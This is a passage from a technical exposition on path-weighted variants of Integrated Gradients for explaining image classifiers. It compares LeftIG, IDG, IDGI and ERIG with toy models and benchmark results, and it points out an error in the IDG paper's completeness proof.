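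LeftIG ranked first in every row and RightIG ranked last. In the first test, LeftIG improved on IG by 11 to 17 percent. This gain is meaningful only if removing pixels is a fair test, which a later section considers.

LeftIG has an advantage in the stability test that is unrelated to the quality of its gradients. A perturbation δ of the input moves the point at path position α by αδ. On the average Inception-v3 path, the mean position is 0.14 before the cut-off and 0.64 after it, so the perturbation moves the images before the cut-off, which LeftIG uses, less than a quarter as far on average as those after it. LeftIG's lower sensitivity therefore does not establish that gradients are noisier near the input, or refute the assumption that noise accumulates near the baseline, which Kamalov and colleagues use to justify their rising weight.

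### How gradients stay large where the output is flat

The output's growth rate dh/dα is the sum of all the features' contributions, so it can be zero when large positive and negative contributions cancel. It also equals the length of the gradient times the length of x − x' times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so the output is flat wherever the gradient is perpendicular to the path, even if the gradient is large.

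This is easy to satisfy in many dimensions. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 features, and the cosine between the path and a randomly chosen direction is typically about 0.003. If the gradient had no particular relation to the path, we would therefore expect the output to be flat even where the gradients are large.

Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) observed this for one photograph in *Guided Integrated Gradients*. The growth rate was close to zero from α = 0.3 onward, while the gradient's magnitude remained high. They also found that gradients at different positions on the path tended to point in similar directions. The unwanted contributions therefore accumulate instead of averaging out, contrary to the white-noise model in the previous section.

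Sarpong and Commey use "saturation" in a second sense, for long stretches of the path where the partial derivatives themselves are close to zero. Such a stretch contributes almost nothing to IG, so cutting it off has little effect. LeftIG differs noticeably from IG only when the output is flat but the individual partial derivatives are not close to zero.

### Noise or opposing evidence

Two features whose contributions cancel may both matter to the model. Suppose the muzzle in a photograph of a dog raises the dog logit and the background lowers it. If both effects grow equally as the image brightens, the logit stays flat, but an explanation should still include both features.

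Gradients on the path cannot distinguish this case from noise. Compare two models with three features, each moving from 0 to 1:

A: min(2x₁, 1) + x₂ − x₃
B: min(2x₁, 1) + 0.01 sin(100(x₂ − x₃)).

On the path, x₂ always equals x₃, so both models' outputs rise from 0 to 1 by α = ½ and then stay flat. Both models have a gradient of 1 for x₂ and −1 for x₃ throughout the path. For both models, IG gives (1, 1, −1), and LeftIG with ψ = 0.9 cuts the path at α = 0.45 and gives (0.9, 0.45, −0.45).

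In model A these IG scores are right. Returning x₂ to 0 lowers the output by 1, and returning x₃ to 0 raises it by 1. In model B, either change alters the output by at most 0.01, because x₂ and x₃ only produce a fine ripple. Kapishnikov and colleagues explain large gradients in image classifiers by a similar effect on a larger scale, in which points with much higher and much lower outputs lie very close to the path.

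LeftIG improves the explanation of B by shrinking the spurious scores from the size of x₁'s score to half of x₁'s score. It makes the explanation of A worse by the same amount. No weight function can do better, because the two models have identical gradients everywhere on the path. Telling them apart requires evaluating them off the path, for example by removing one feature at a time.

Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, argue that all the cancelling contributions are noise. They split each small step of the path into a part parallel to the gradient and a part perpendicular to it. They discard the perpendicular part because moving along it leaves the output unchanged. Each feature then receives a share of the output's change equal to its squared gradient divided by the sum of the squared gradients.

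Those shares are never negative, so whenever the output rises, every feature gets a score of zero or more. In model A, the gradient on the first half of the path is (2, 1, −1) and the output rises by 1, so the scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The third feature gets a positive score although it lowers the output by 1. A rule that treats every change with no net effect as noise therefore also removes evidence against the prediction.

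Still, some evidence suggests that much of what IG reports for single pixels is closer to model B. If the scores reflected real effects, their sum over a set of pixels should predict how removing those pixels changes the logit. Murphy and Shrestha (2026) tested this with random sets of pixels on 1,000 ImageNet images in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*. For IG, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.020 on ResNet-50 and 0.023 on ViT-B/16, a transformer.

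Their own method replaces the model's output at each step with its average over many noisy copies of the image, and it reached correlations of 0.080 and 0.081. This averaging flattens the ripple in model B but leaves the linear terms in model A intact, so the improvement suggests that ripples account for part of the problem. However, the test covers the whole path, and a correlation of 0.08 is still very low.

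### Later networks

Miglani and colleagues tested three networks from 2014 and 2015. More recent studies are relevant to parts of their result but do not repeat the comparison of norms.

Murphy and Shrestha measured how much absolute attribution each step of the path contributes, averaged over 100 images. IG accumulated most of it early in the path, far from the input. This result and the finding that RightIG is larger than LeftIG could both hold if gradients change direction more often near the baseline, because the two studies used different measures. When a pixel's contributions alternate between positive and negative, they add up in Murphy and Shrestha's total of absolute step sizes but cancel in the norm of an integral, which the other study used. The networks also differ, so the size of RightIG on current classifiers remains uncertain.

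*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, which found noisier gradients where the output is flat, also compared IG with IDGI on six networks, three of them transformers. IDGI gives no credit to steps that leave the output unchanged. It did better than IG on insertion tests for all six networks, but worse on overlap with the outline of the object. On ViT-Base, for example, IDGI scored 0.692 against 0.535 on insertion and 0.007 against 0.054 on overlap. These differences also reflect IDGI's use of squared gradients, so they are only indirect evidence about cutting off the flat part of the path.

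LeftIG also gives full weight to any flat stretch at the start of the path, because it removes only what comes after α*. Walker and colleagues make a similar criticism and report that LeftIG scores below their own method. Their method, described in the next section, weights each point by the growth of the output.

Gradients at the input are not always worse for language models. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compared IG with gradient × input on six models and two text datasets, by deleting the highest-ranked words and recording the drop in the log-probability of the correct next word. Gradient × input did better in six of the twelve combinations, the two were within 0.01 in five, and IG did better in one. IG used only 20 points along the path, so numerical error may explain part of its weaker results.

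### LeftIG explains a faded image

LeftIG is exactly the IG explanation of c = x' + α*(x − x'), the faded copy of the input at the cut-off. This follows from the previous section, which showed that applying IG to a faded copy amounts to stopping the integral at that copy's position. RightIG is the IG explanation of the original image with c as the baseline. For the average image in the Inception-v3 experiment, c has 28 percent of the original's contrast against grey, and LeftIG explains why the logit has already made 90 percent of its rise at this faint copy.

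How well the faint copy stands in for the full input depends on whether the network uses the same features for both. In the photograph of the camera, the area above the camera gained importance as α increased. Leaving out that gain was harmless, because blacking out the area did not lower the camera's probability. In model A, the same cut removes more than half of two real effects.

The choice of ψ also changes the image that LeftIG explains. Raising ψ from 0.9 to 0.99 nearly doubles the contrast of the average copy for Inception-v3, and neither value is more correct under the method. As a precaution, Miglani and colleagues advise plotting the output and the size of the gradient along the path, and comparing LeftIG with IG if the saturated stretch contributes a lot.

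LeftIG gives the path a weight of 1 before α* and 0 after it, but the semivalue theorem doesn't cover it because α* depends on the model. Here α* is the point where the output reaches 90 percent of its rise. For F₁ = x₁, α* is 0.9 and the scores are (0.9, 0). For F₂ = min(2x₂, 1), α* is 0.45 and the scores are (0, 0.9). Linearity would require the scores for F₁ + F₂ to be the sum, (0.9, 0.9), but α* for the combined model is 0.8 and the scores are (0.8, 1).

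### Transforming the output

Changing the output that one explains has the same effect as changing the weight. Let φ be an increasing function, such as the one that turns a logit into a probability. By the chain rule, the gradient of φ(F) at position α is φ'(h(α)) times the gradient of F, where h(α) is the output of F at that position. The IG score for the transformed output is therefore

IGᵢ(φ(F)) = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) ∫₀¹ φ'(h(α)) ∂F/∂xᵢ(x' + α(x − x')) dα.

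This is weighted IG for F with g(α) = φ'(h(α)), so the weight is larger where φ is steeper. Since the left side is an ordinary IG score for φ(F), the scores sum to φ(F(x)) − φ(F(x')), which makes them complete for φ(F) but not for F.

Truncation corresponds to capping the output with φ(y) = min(y, c*), where c* is the output at the cut-off α*. Then φ' is 1 below the cap and 0 above it. If the output rises all along the path, the weight drops from 1 to 0 at α*, which gives LeftIG. In that case, LeftIG explains the output capped at 90 percent of its total rise. If the output later dips below the cap, attributing the capped output gives a different result, because it includes the gradients from the dip, which LeftIG leaves out.

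Conversely, if h rises strictly along the path, each output value occurs at only one position, so using a positive weight g is equivalent to transforming the output by a function φ with φ'(y) = g(h⁻¹(y)). For F(x) = x², with x moving from 0 to 1, the weight 2α corresponds to φ(y) = (4/3)y^(3/2). The transformed output, (4/3)x³, rises from 0 to 4/3, which is the weighted score from the first section.

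For the model (2x₁ − x₁²) + x₂², whose output is 2α, the same ramp corresponds to φ(y) = y²/2. So with a fixed weight on the path, the scores explain a different transformation of the output for each model and each image. If the transformation is fixed instead, the scores keep the same meaning and the weight varies.

### Probability with two classes

With two classes, the probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the difference between the two logits. Its derivative with respect to z is p(1 − p). Explaining the probability with IG therefore weights the gradients of z by p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p = ½ and approaches zero as p nears 0 or 1.

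Which part of the path gets the most weight depends on where the logit starts and ends. If the logit rises evenly from 0 to 8, the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9997, and the weight falls from 0.25 at the baseline to about 0.0003 at the input. The first quarter of the path then has 76 percent of the total weight. If the logit rises evenly from −4 to 4, the weight peaks in the middle, and the middle half of the path has 79 percent of the total.

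To see what this does to the features, take the logit

z = z₀ + 4(2x₁ − x₁²) + 4x₂²

with both features moving from 0 to 1. It rises evenly by 8 from its starting value z₀. IG for the logit gives each feature 4, whatever z₀ is. As in the earlier two-feature example, x₁ acts mostly near the baseline and x₂ mostly near the input.

| Range of the logit | Weight at α = 0 | Weight at α = ½ | Weight at α = 1 | Share of the probability's rise, x₁ / x₂ |
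|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 0.25 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 83% / 17% |
| −4 to 4 | 0.018 | 0.25 | 0.018 | 50% / 50% |
| −8 to 0 | 0.0003 | 0.018 | 0.25 | 17% / 83% |

The three models differ only by a constant, which doesn't affect the logit's gradients. But the feature that gets the most credit for the probability differs between them, because the probability changes mainly around ½. Explaining a probability therefore emphasises the baseline end when the prediction is confident, but can emphasise the input end when the probability is still rising as the path reaches the input.

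The two explanations suit different questions. When the logit rises from 4 to 8, the probability rises by less than two percentage points, from 0.982 to 0.9997. That change may be negligible to someone asking why the model prefers this class. But the model's probability for the other class falls from about 180 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, which matters to someone who cares about rare errors.

Explaining the logarithm of the probability is a middle option between explaining the logit and explaining the probability. Its derivative with respect to z is 1 − p, which is nearly 1 when p is small and approaches 0 only as p approaches 1. On the path from z = −8 to z = 0, this weight falls only from about 1 to 0.5, so the attributions stay fairly close to those for the logit.

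### Probability with many classes

With more than two classes, the probability of the target class t also depends on the logits of the others. Differentiating the softmax function gives

∂pₜ/∂xᵢ = pₜ(1 − pₜ) ∂zₜ/∂xᵢ − Σ_{k≠t} pₜpₖ ∂zₖ/∂xᵢ.

Miglani and colleagues set the second part aside to show how the factor pₜ(1 − pₜ) can shrink gradients in the saturated region. To see what the whole expression means, note that 1 − pₜ is the sum of the other probabilities, so that

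∂pₜ/∂xᵢ = Σ_{k≠t} pₜpₖ (∂zₜ/∂xᵢ − ∂zₖ/∂xᵢ).

IG for a probability is therefore a sum of weighted IG explanations, one for the target's lead over each competitor. The explanation for competitor k is weighted by pₜpₖ at each point along the path. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the corresponding result for Grad-CAM heat maps.

Suppose that at some position the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to one breed of dog, 0.39 to a similar breed and 0.01 to a car. The weight on the difference between the breeds is 0.234, and the weight on the difference between the first breed and the car is 0.006. A feature that raises the logits of both breeds equally, such as a general dog shape, gets almost no credit at this position, but it would get full credit in an explanation of the first breed's logit.

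The weights on the competitors add up to pₜ(1 − pₜ), which helps to reconcile the 2016 and 2020 findings about saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues explained probabilities. For the reflex camera, the final probability is 0.9938, so the total weight at the input is about 0.006, a fortieth of its maximum. The probability's gradients would therefore be small at the input even if the logits' gradients were not. Miglani and colleagues explained logits, whose gradients lack this factor.

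However, explaining the probability does not always remove the saturated region. In Bhat and Raychowdhury's photograph, the probability levels off after α = 0.25, but the total weight is 0.14 at that point and still 0.10 at the input, so the last three quarters of the path keep much of their influence.

### Choosing between logit and probability

Logits have a weakness that no path weight can correct. Adding the same quantity to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if that quantity depends on the input. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, point out that two networks could therefore give identical probabilities for every image but have very different logit gradients. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not favour either network.

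*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem by altering a classifier so that every logit depends strongly on one corner of its last pooling layer. The probabilities and the Grad-CAM maps based on them stayed the same, but the maps based on logits became badly distorted. IG has the same weakness because it is linear, so adding a function s(x) to every logit adds the IG scores of s to each class's explanation.

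If s keeps growing all the way to the input, it also moves Split IG's cut-off α* toward 1 without changing any prediction. Conversely, if the target logit is flat while the competing logits are still falling, the model is still becoming more certain in a region that Split IG treats as saturated.

Lerma and Lucas recommend probabilities for IG on these grounds. They add that the gradient of the correct class's probability determines the gradient of the loss, whereas the gradient of its logit alone does not. By contrast, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that the path-integration methods in its comparison performed better on logits.

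One possible reason is that explaining a probability concentrates the weight on a short part of the path. Under the white-noise model, if the logit rises evenly from 0 to 8, the normalised weight would make the variance of the scores 2.7 times that of IG. The benchmark does not test this explanation.

Explaining the difference between the target's logit and a chosen competitor's avoids both problems. Anything added to both logits cancels, and the difference equals log(pₜ/pₖ), so it depends only on the probabilities. It does not flatten merely because the model is confident, and IG can explain it with uniform weight along the path. The user has to choose the competitor, and the scores for a dog breed will differ depending on whether it is compared with a similar breed or a car.

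## Weighting each point by how fast the output is changing

LeftIG drops the weight from 1 to 0 at a single cut-off, so it keeps any flat stretch at the start of the path. Integrated Decision Gradients (IDG; Walker et al., preprint 2023, AAAI 2024) instead weights each gradient in proportion to how fast the output is rising at that point on the path.

Walker and colleagues use the term "decision region" for the stretch of the path where the output climbs from near zero to its final value. In their main example, the gradients from this region outline the object, while those from the saturated stretches look like noise. They consider the gradient at α = 0.02 an excellent explanation on its own.

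### An axiom for points on the path

They turn this observation into an axiom, "Sensitivity (path integrals)", which requires the gradient at position α to contribute to the attribution exactly when F'(α), the output's growth rate there, is not zero.

IG violates the first half of this axiom when the features' contributions cancel on a flat stretch of the path. Such cancellation can come from noise or from real opposing effects, but the axiom treats all of it as noise.

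To satisfy the axiom, Walker and colleagues multiply each gradient by the growth rate:

IDGᵢ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) ∫₀¹ F'(α) ∂F/∂xᵢ(x' + α(x − x')) dα

IDG is weighted IG with g(α) = F'(α). The IDG paper calls it the only path method that satisfies the axiom, and attributes this to the factor F'(α). But |F'(α)| and F'(α)² would also work, since they too are zero exactly where the output is flat. The paper conjectures that importance should be proportional to growth.

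The weight integrates to F(x) − F(x'), so dividing by that difference normalises it. IG averages the gradient over equal steps along the path. If the output rises all along the path, normalised IDG instead averages the gradient over equal steps in the output, so the part of the path that produces the last 10 percent of the rise gets 10 percent of the weight. On the average Inception-v3 path in the LeftIG experiment, that part covers 72 percent of the path, so IG gives it 72 percent of the weight.

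IDG can give more weight to either end of the path, depending on how the output changes along it. For the simplified version of Bhat and Raychowdhury's photograph, it gives 93 percent of the weight to the first quarter of the path, at the baseline end. For F(x) = x² with x moving from 0 to 1, the growth rate is 2α, so the weight increases linearly toward the input.

The choice between logit and probability affects IDG through both the gradient and the growth rate. In the two-class example where the logit rises evenly from 0 to 8, IG applied to the probability puts 76 percent of the weight on the first quarter of the path, and normalised IDG puts 92 percent there. Both methods weight the path evenly when applied to the logit.

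### Adaptive sampling

A narrow decision region is easy to miss with evenly spaced samples. For one image, Walker and colleagues needed 600 even samples to get a map as good as the one that 50 well-placed samples produced. Their algorithm places the samples as follows:

1. Divide the path into N equal intervals and compute the output at the ends of each.
2. Divide each interval's rise in output by the total rise, multiply by the sample budget M, and round to a whole number.
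3. Spread that many samples evenly across the interval.
4. Multiply the gradient at each sample by F'(α) and by the length of path that the sample represents.
5. Add up the results and multiply each feature's total by its change from the baseline.

They set both N and M to 50, after measuring deletion scores on ten images for values between 5 and 100.

Because the second step rounds the number of samples in each interval, the algorithm also cuts off stretches where the output grows slowly, wherever they lie on the path. When N equals M, an interval's sample count is its growth rate divided by the average growth rate, rounded. An interval therefore gets no samples if the output falls there or grows less than half as fast as average. For the simplified photograph, the intervals in the first quarter of the path get about four samples each, and the rest get none.

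### Results on ImageNet

Walker and colleagues compared five methods on 5,000 ImageNet images, five from each class, using ResNet101, ResNet152 and ResNeXt. IG, LeftIG and IDG each used 50 samples and a black baseline. The other two methods, Guided IG and Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI), follow curved paths designed to avoid saturated regions.

The insertion test here starts from a blurred image, and the deletion test replaces pixels with black. Two other insertion tests add pixels in increasingly large groups: the Accuracy Information Curve (AIC), which records accuracy, and the Softmax Information Curve (SIC), which records probability. The table gives the results for ResNet101. Lower scores are better for deletion, and higher scores are better for the other tests.

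| Test | IG | LeftIG | Guided IG | AGI | IDG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 0.571 | 0.589 | 0.626 | 0.675 | 0.701 |
| SIC | 0.498 | 0.522 | 0.559 | 0.609 | 0.638 |
| Insertion | 0.498 | 0.535 | 0.547 | 0.561 | 0.592 |
| Deletion | 0.181 | 0.148 | 0.155 | 0.172 | 0.108 |

IDG also ranked first on all four tests for the other two networks. On ResNeXt, for example, its insertion score was 0.324, compared with 0.276 for IG, and its deletion score was 0.068, compared with 0.101. A later section discusses whether these tests can justify a weight.

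An ablation on ResNet101 tried to separate the effect of the weight from that of the sampling.

| | Even sampling | Adaptive sampling |
|---|---|---|
| IG, insertion | 0.513 | 0.532 |
| IDG, insertion | 0.546 | 0.586 |
| IG, deletion | 0.167 | 0.146 |
| IDG, deletion | 0.135 | 0.110 |

The weight raises the insertion score by 0.033 with even sampling and 0.054 with adaptive sampling. Switching from even to adaptive sampling raises it by 0.019 for IG and 0.040 for IDG. Because IDG with even sampling beats IG with adaptive sampling, Walker and colleagues conclude that the weight, rather than the sampling, solves the saturation problem.

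The weight seems to be the larger factor, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. If IG used the algorithm as printed, it also skipped the parts of the path where the output changes slowly, which amounts to giving them a weight of zero. In addition, 50 evenly spaced samples approximate IDG's integral poorly. A cleaner test would run both methods with several hundred evenly spaced samples.

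With 50 even samples, IDG's gains over IG (0.033 on insertion and 0.032 on deletion) are slightly smaller than LeftIG's gains in the main table (0.037 and 0.033). This suggests that a simple cut-off can do about as well as the graded weight when the sampling is the same. The evidence is indirect because IG's scores differ between the two tables, so the images may differ too.

### Which of IG's axioms survive

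Walker and colleagues state that IDG keeps completeness, sensitivity, implementation invariance and linearity, provided that the path is monotone and the output is non-decreasing. They cite *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* for the claim that IG also needs these conditions. That paper instead states that path methods satisfy completeness and linearity whether or not the output ever falls, and that the non-decreasing condition is an assumption of a uniqueness theorem. The theorem comes from cost sharing, where greater demand can't lower the total cost.

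Small examples are enough to test the claim for IDG. Every feature in the table moves from 0 to 1.

| Model | IG | IDG | Non-decreasing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 1 | 4/3 | yes |
| 2x² | 2 | 16/3 | yes |
| x₁ + x₂² | (1, 1) | (2, 7/3) | yes |
| x₁ − x₂ | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | only along the straight line |
| x₁ − 3x₂ | (1, −3) | (−2, 6) | no |

The first row shows that completeness fails within the paper's own assumption, because the output rises by 1 and the score is 4/3. In general, the IDG scores sum to

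Σᵢ IDGᵢ = ∫₀¹ F'(α)² dα,

which is at least the square of the output's total change. Even the units are wrong, since a change in logits produces scores in squared logits. Dividing by F(x) − F(x') corrects the units, but if the output ends higher than it began, the sum is still too large unless the output rises at a constant rate. For the photograph, the normalised scores add up to about 3.1, although the probability rises by only 0.89.

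Rescaling the scores to the right total is safer here than with the fixed weights discussed earlier. If the output is higher at the input than at the baseline, the normalised scores sum to at least the true change, so the correcting factor lies between 0 and 1 and can't reverse any signs. The correction also leaves the ranking unchanged, so it wouldn't affect the ImageNet results.

Linearity also fails when the assumption holds. Doubling F doubles both the gradient and the growth rate, so the scores quadruple (second row). Normalising fixes the scaling but doesn't make the scores additive. For x₁ and x₂² as separate models, normalised IDG gives 1 and 4/3. For their sum, it gives 1 and 7/6, so x₂ loses credit because of a term that doesn't contain it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's proof of linearity for IG works because the gradient appears only once in the integral. IDG's integral contains a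 product of two derivatives of F, which creates cross terms between the models.

For x₁ − x₂, the two features' effects cancel at every point on the path, so IDG gives both features zero, even though returning either one to 0 would change the output by 1. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* calls a model non-decreasing only if its output never falls on any monotone path between baseline and input, which excludes this example. However, the appendix to the IDG paper considers only the straight line and allows the output to stay constant along parts of it, so its definition includes the example.

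Neither reading of the assumption covers the sign reversal in the last row. The output falls by 2, so the weight is negative and flips the signs of IG's scores, making the score for x₁ negative and the score for x₂ positive. IDG also gives the models F and −F the same scores. Using |F'(α)| as the weight would satisfy the path axiom and avoid both problems, giving (2, −6) in the last row.

This weighting still preserves several properties. A feature the model doesn't depend on still gets a score of zero, and symmetric features with equal values still get equal scores. Implementation invariance holds because the weight depends only on F. Sensitivity in its original sense also holds, because if only one feature differs from the baseline and the output changes, that feature's score is ∫ F'(α)² dα, which is positive.

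### The error in the proof

The appendix to the IDG paper argues that IDG is a path method and therefore inherits the axioms. It first assumes that the output rises strictly along the path, and then uses the output β = F(x' + α(x − x')) as the variable of integration in place of α. Since dβ = F'(α) dα, the growth rate disappears from the integral:

IDGᵢ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) ∫ ∂F/∂xᵢ dβ.

Here β runs from F(x') to F(x), and the gradient is evaluated at the point where the output equals β. The argument is correct up to here, apart from some loose notation.

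The error is in the next sentence, which says that this integral has the same form as IG. A path method multiplies the gradient by the rate at which feature i changes with respect to the variable of integration. With β as the variable, that rate is (xᵢ − x'ᵢ)/F'(α). The appendix keeps xᵢ − x'ᵢ but omits 1/F'(α), and restoring that factor gives IG.

For F(x) = x², the output at position α is β = α², and the gradient there is 2√β. The appendix's integral is ∫₀¹ 2√β dβ = 4/3, which is the IDG score. Multiplying the integrand by the speed, 1/(2√β), gives ∫₀¹ 1 dβ = 1, which is the IG score. Leaving out the speed factor turns a path integral into a weighted one, as the first section showed.

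The appendix then extends the argument to non-decreasing models by removing the flat stretches. This step has a separate problem, because removing a flat stretch can change the IG scores of individual features even though it preserves their sum. For x₁ − x₂, the entire path is flat, so this step removes all of it.

### Dividing up each step's output change

The path axiom doesn't require giving up completeness. Two other methods also give no credit where the output is flat, but their scores always add up to the right total. Both divide the path into steps and use the formula

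attributionᵢ = Σₖ wᵢ(k) ΔFₖ,

where ΔFₖ is the change in output during step k and wᵢ(k) is feature i's share of it. The shares are non-negative and add up to 1 at each step, so the features together receive exactly ΔFₖ. Adding up the steps cancels all the intermediate outputs and leaves F(x) − F(x').

Completeness holds exactly with any number of steps, even one, so the completeness gap is always zero and no longer shows whether the user has taken enough samples.

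The first method is Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI), the squared-gradient rule of Yang and colleagues from the previous section:

wᵢ = gᵢ² / Σⱼ gⱼ²,

where gᵢ is the gradient of feature i at the start of the step. The other, Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients (ERIG), comes from *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* and uses

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ),

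where the temperature τ controls how evenly the method spreads the credit. This formula gives the most even shares possible, as measured by entropy, among those whose average squared gradient reaches a chosen threshold. A small τ gives nearly everything to the feature with the largest gradient, and a large τ gives all features nearly equal shares.

The methods give different attributions even on a linear model. Let F = 3x₁ + x₂, with a third feature that the model doesn't use, and let all three features move from 0 to 1.

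| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ (unused) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| IDG | 12 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| IDG, normalised | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| IDGI | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 4 |
| ERIG, τ = 3 | 3.57 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 4 |

Returning x₁ to 0 lowers the output by 3, and returning x₂ to 0 lowers it by 1. The IDGI and ERIG attributions sum to the right total but divide it wrongly between the features. ERIG also violates the dummy axiom. The exponential of zero is 1, so every feature gets a positive share, even one that doesn't affect the output.

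Yang and colleagues acknowledge that IDGI breaks linearity but consider this minor, because people usually explain complex networks, not linear combinations of models. Doubling F doubles the IDGI scores without changing each feature's share of the total. With ERIG, doubling F changes the shares too. In the example above, the share of x₁ would rise from 89 percent to more than 99.99 percent, so the effect of a given τ depends on the scale of the output.

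Neither formula contains the feature's own change, xᵢ − x'ᵢ. If x₂ stays at 0 while x₁ moves to 1, the output rises by 3, and IDGI attributes 2.7 to x₁ and 0.3 to x₂. Black pixels can therefore receive credit with a black baseline, which is impossible under IG, but the score no longer measures what the feature's change contributed. The shares also depend on the units of measurement. Rescaling x₁ to run from 0 to 10, with a coefficient of 0.3, leaves the model's predictions the same but changes IDGI's scores from (3.6, 0.4) to about (0.33, 3.67). This matters more for tables of mixed measurements than for images, because pixels share a scale.

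For x₁ − x₂, both methods give each feature zero, as IDG does. These attributions have the correct sum but miss two real effects.

### Evidence for IDGI

Yang and colleagues applied IDGI to three kinds of path on 11 ImageNet classifiers, using 200 steps per path and between 33,000 and 39,000 correctly classified images per classifier. IDGI improved the insertion score for every combination of path and classifier. With the straight path on InceptionV3, for example, the score rose from 0.348 to 0.478.

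Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, repeated the study on ten classifiers and obtained mostly similar results. They also examined the geometric argument behind the formula. IDGI replaces each step along the path with a move in the direction of the gradient that is meant to produce the same change in output. The length of this move is ΔFₖ divided by the length of the gradient vector. This comes from a first-order Taylor approximation, which is accurate only when the move is short. Singhi and Kumari tested 8 to 128 steps and found that IDGI is more sensitive to the number of steps than the underlying IG method. Users should therefore compare maps made with different numbers of steps, since the completeness gap can't reveal a problem.

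The evidence on whether IDGI highlights the right object seems contradictory. Yang and colleagues report better localisation than IG on all 11 classifiers, while the ERIG paper finds worse overlap with the object. Different scoring rules probably explain much of this disagreement. One of Yang and colleagues' measures depends only on the ranking of pixels, and two others use the best threshold for each image. The ERIG paper scales each map from 0 to 1 and averages the overlap across fixed thresholds. According to its analysis, IDGI concentrates credit in a few very large values, so most of the object would fall below those thresholds.

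### Evidence for Entropy-Regularized IG

The main experiments in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* compare ERIG with five other methods on six ImageNet classifiers, using 200 steps and τ = 3. On insertion and deletion tests, ERIG performed about as well as the best competitor, with an average lead of 0.44 percent. Its advantage was larger on other measures:

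- **Localisation:** on average, ERIG scored about 28 percent higher than the next-best method. On ResNet101 its overlap with the object was 0.162, compared with 0.078 for IG and 0.021 for IDGI.
- **Stability:** small random perturbations of the image changed its scores about 55 times less than those of the next-best method. The advantage grew to about 90 times against IG and IDGI when an algorithm searched for the most damaging perturbations.
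- **Noise:** two estimators borrowed from image processing found the least pixel-to-pixel noise in its maps on every network.

The stability result has a theoretical basis. When the input changes slightly, an ERIG score can change because the output's growth along the path changes or because the shares change. The paper proves an upper bound on each effect. The first bound doesn't depend on τ, and the second shrinks in proportion to 1/τ.

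But a method can easily achieve stability by ignoring the model's gradients. As τ grows, every feature's score approaches (F(x) − F(x'))/n, where n is the number of features. A map of equal scores has no pixel-to-pixel noise and is very stable, but contains no information about individual features. In the paper's experiments, the noise measure kept improving as τ increased, while fidelity and localisation peaked at intermediate values. The noise measure also depends on the scale of the scores, because it is the negative base-10 logarithm of the noise variance. Dividing every score by 1,000 would raise it by 6, close to ERIG's smallest lead of 6.7. The paper warns that low noise and high stability don't guarantee a faithful explanation.

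The localisation results and those from FunnyBirds, a dataset of synthetic birds assembled from labelled parts, are therefore more informative. One FunnyBirds test checks whether an explanation credits parts whose removal barely changes the model's output. On ResNet-50, ERIG scored 0.872, IG 0.810 and IDGI 0.788 (higher is better). ERIG scored highest even though it violates the dummy axiom, perhaps because the test counts a part as important only if its share of the total credit exceeds a threshold.

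Like IDGI, ERIG can't give a feature a negative score while the output is rising. The paper also tested a variant that restores the sign of each gradient. Overlap with the object improved on all six networks, reaching 0.251 on ResNet101, but insertion scores fell by 0.04 to 0.30. The variant also loses completeness because its signed shares no longer add up to 1.

In another variant, the temperature fell steadily from 10¹⁰ at the baseline to 10⁻¹⁰ at the input. This spread credit for changes near the baseline evenly over all pixels and gave almost all the credit for changes near the input to the pixel with the largest gradient. The idea was that gradients near the input are more informative. Deletion scores worsened by 0.20 to 0.35 on every network, although insertion scores improved on two of the six. Because the schedule is so extreme, these results don't show that gradients near the input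 are uninformative. One likely problem is that the schedule concentrates credit most in the saturated region, regardless of how the output changes there.

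## Using one endpoint alone: gradients at the input or at the baseline

All the weightings so far combine gradients from many points on the path. The two extreme weightings use a single gradient from one endpoint, which takes one backward pass to compute. With all the weight at α = 1, the score of feature i is

(xᵢ − x'ᵢ) ∂F/∂xᵢ(x).

With a zero baseline this is gradient × input. Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, point out that it equals IG with one step, because the usual sum places its only sample at the input. With all the weight at α = 0, the score is

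(xᵢ − x'ᵢ) ∂F/∂xᵢ(x').

These scores sum to the change in output that a first-order Taylor expansion at the baseline predicts. Both methods extrapolate a slope over the whole distance between baseline and input, but from opposite ends.

For the model (2x₁ − x₁²) + x₂², with both features moving from 0 to 1, the input gradient gives scores of (0, 2) and the baseline gradient gives (2, 0). The first feature scores 0 at the input because its effect has levelled off there, and the second scores 0 at the baseline because its effect has not yet begun. Both pairs of scores have the correct sum of 2, but each feature's true effect is 1.

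### When the input is saturated

In the one-feature network from the first section, F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with x moving from 0 to 2, the output is flat at the input. The gradient there is 0, so the input-end score is 0, while IG gives 1. The gradient at the baseline is 1 and x changes by 2, so the baseline-end score is 2, twice the true rise in the output.

Walker and colleagues give an incorrect IG value for this network. It equals the baseline-end score because they multiply the gradient on the rising part of the path by the whole change in x.

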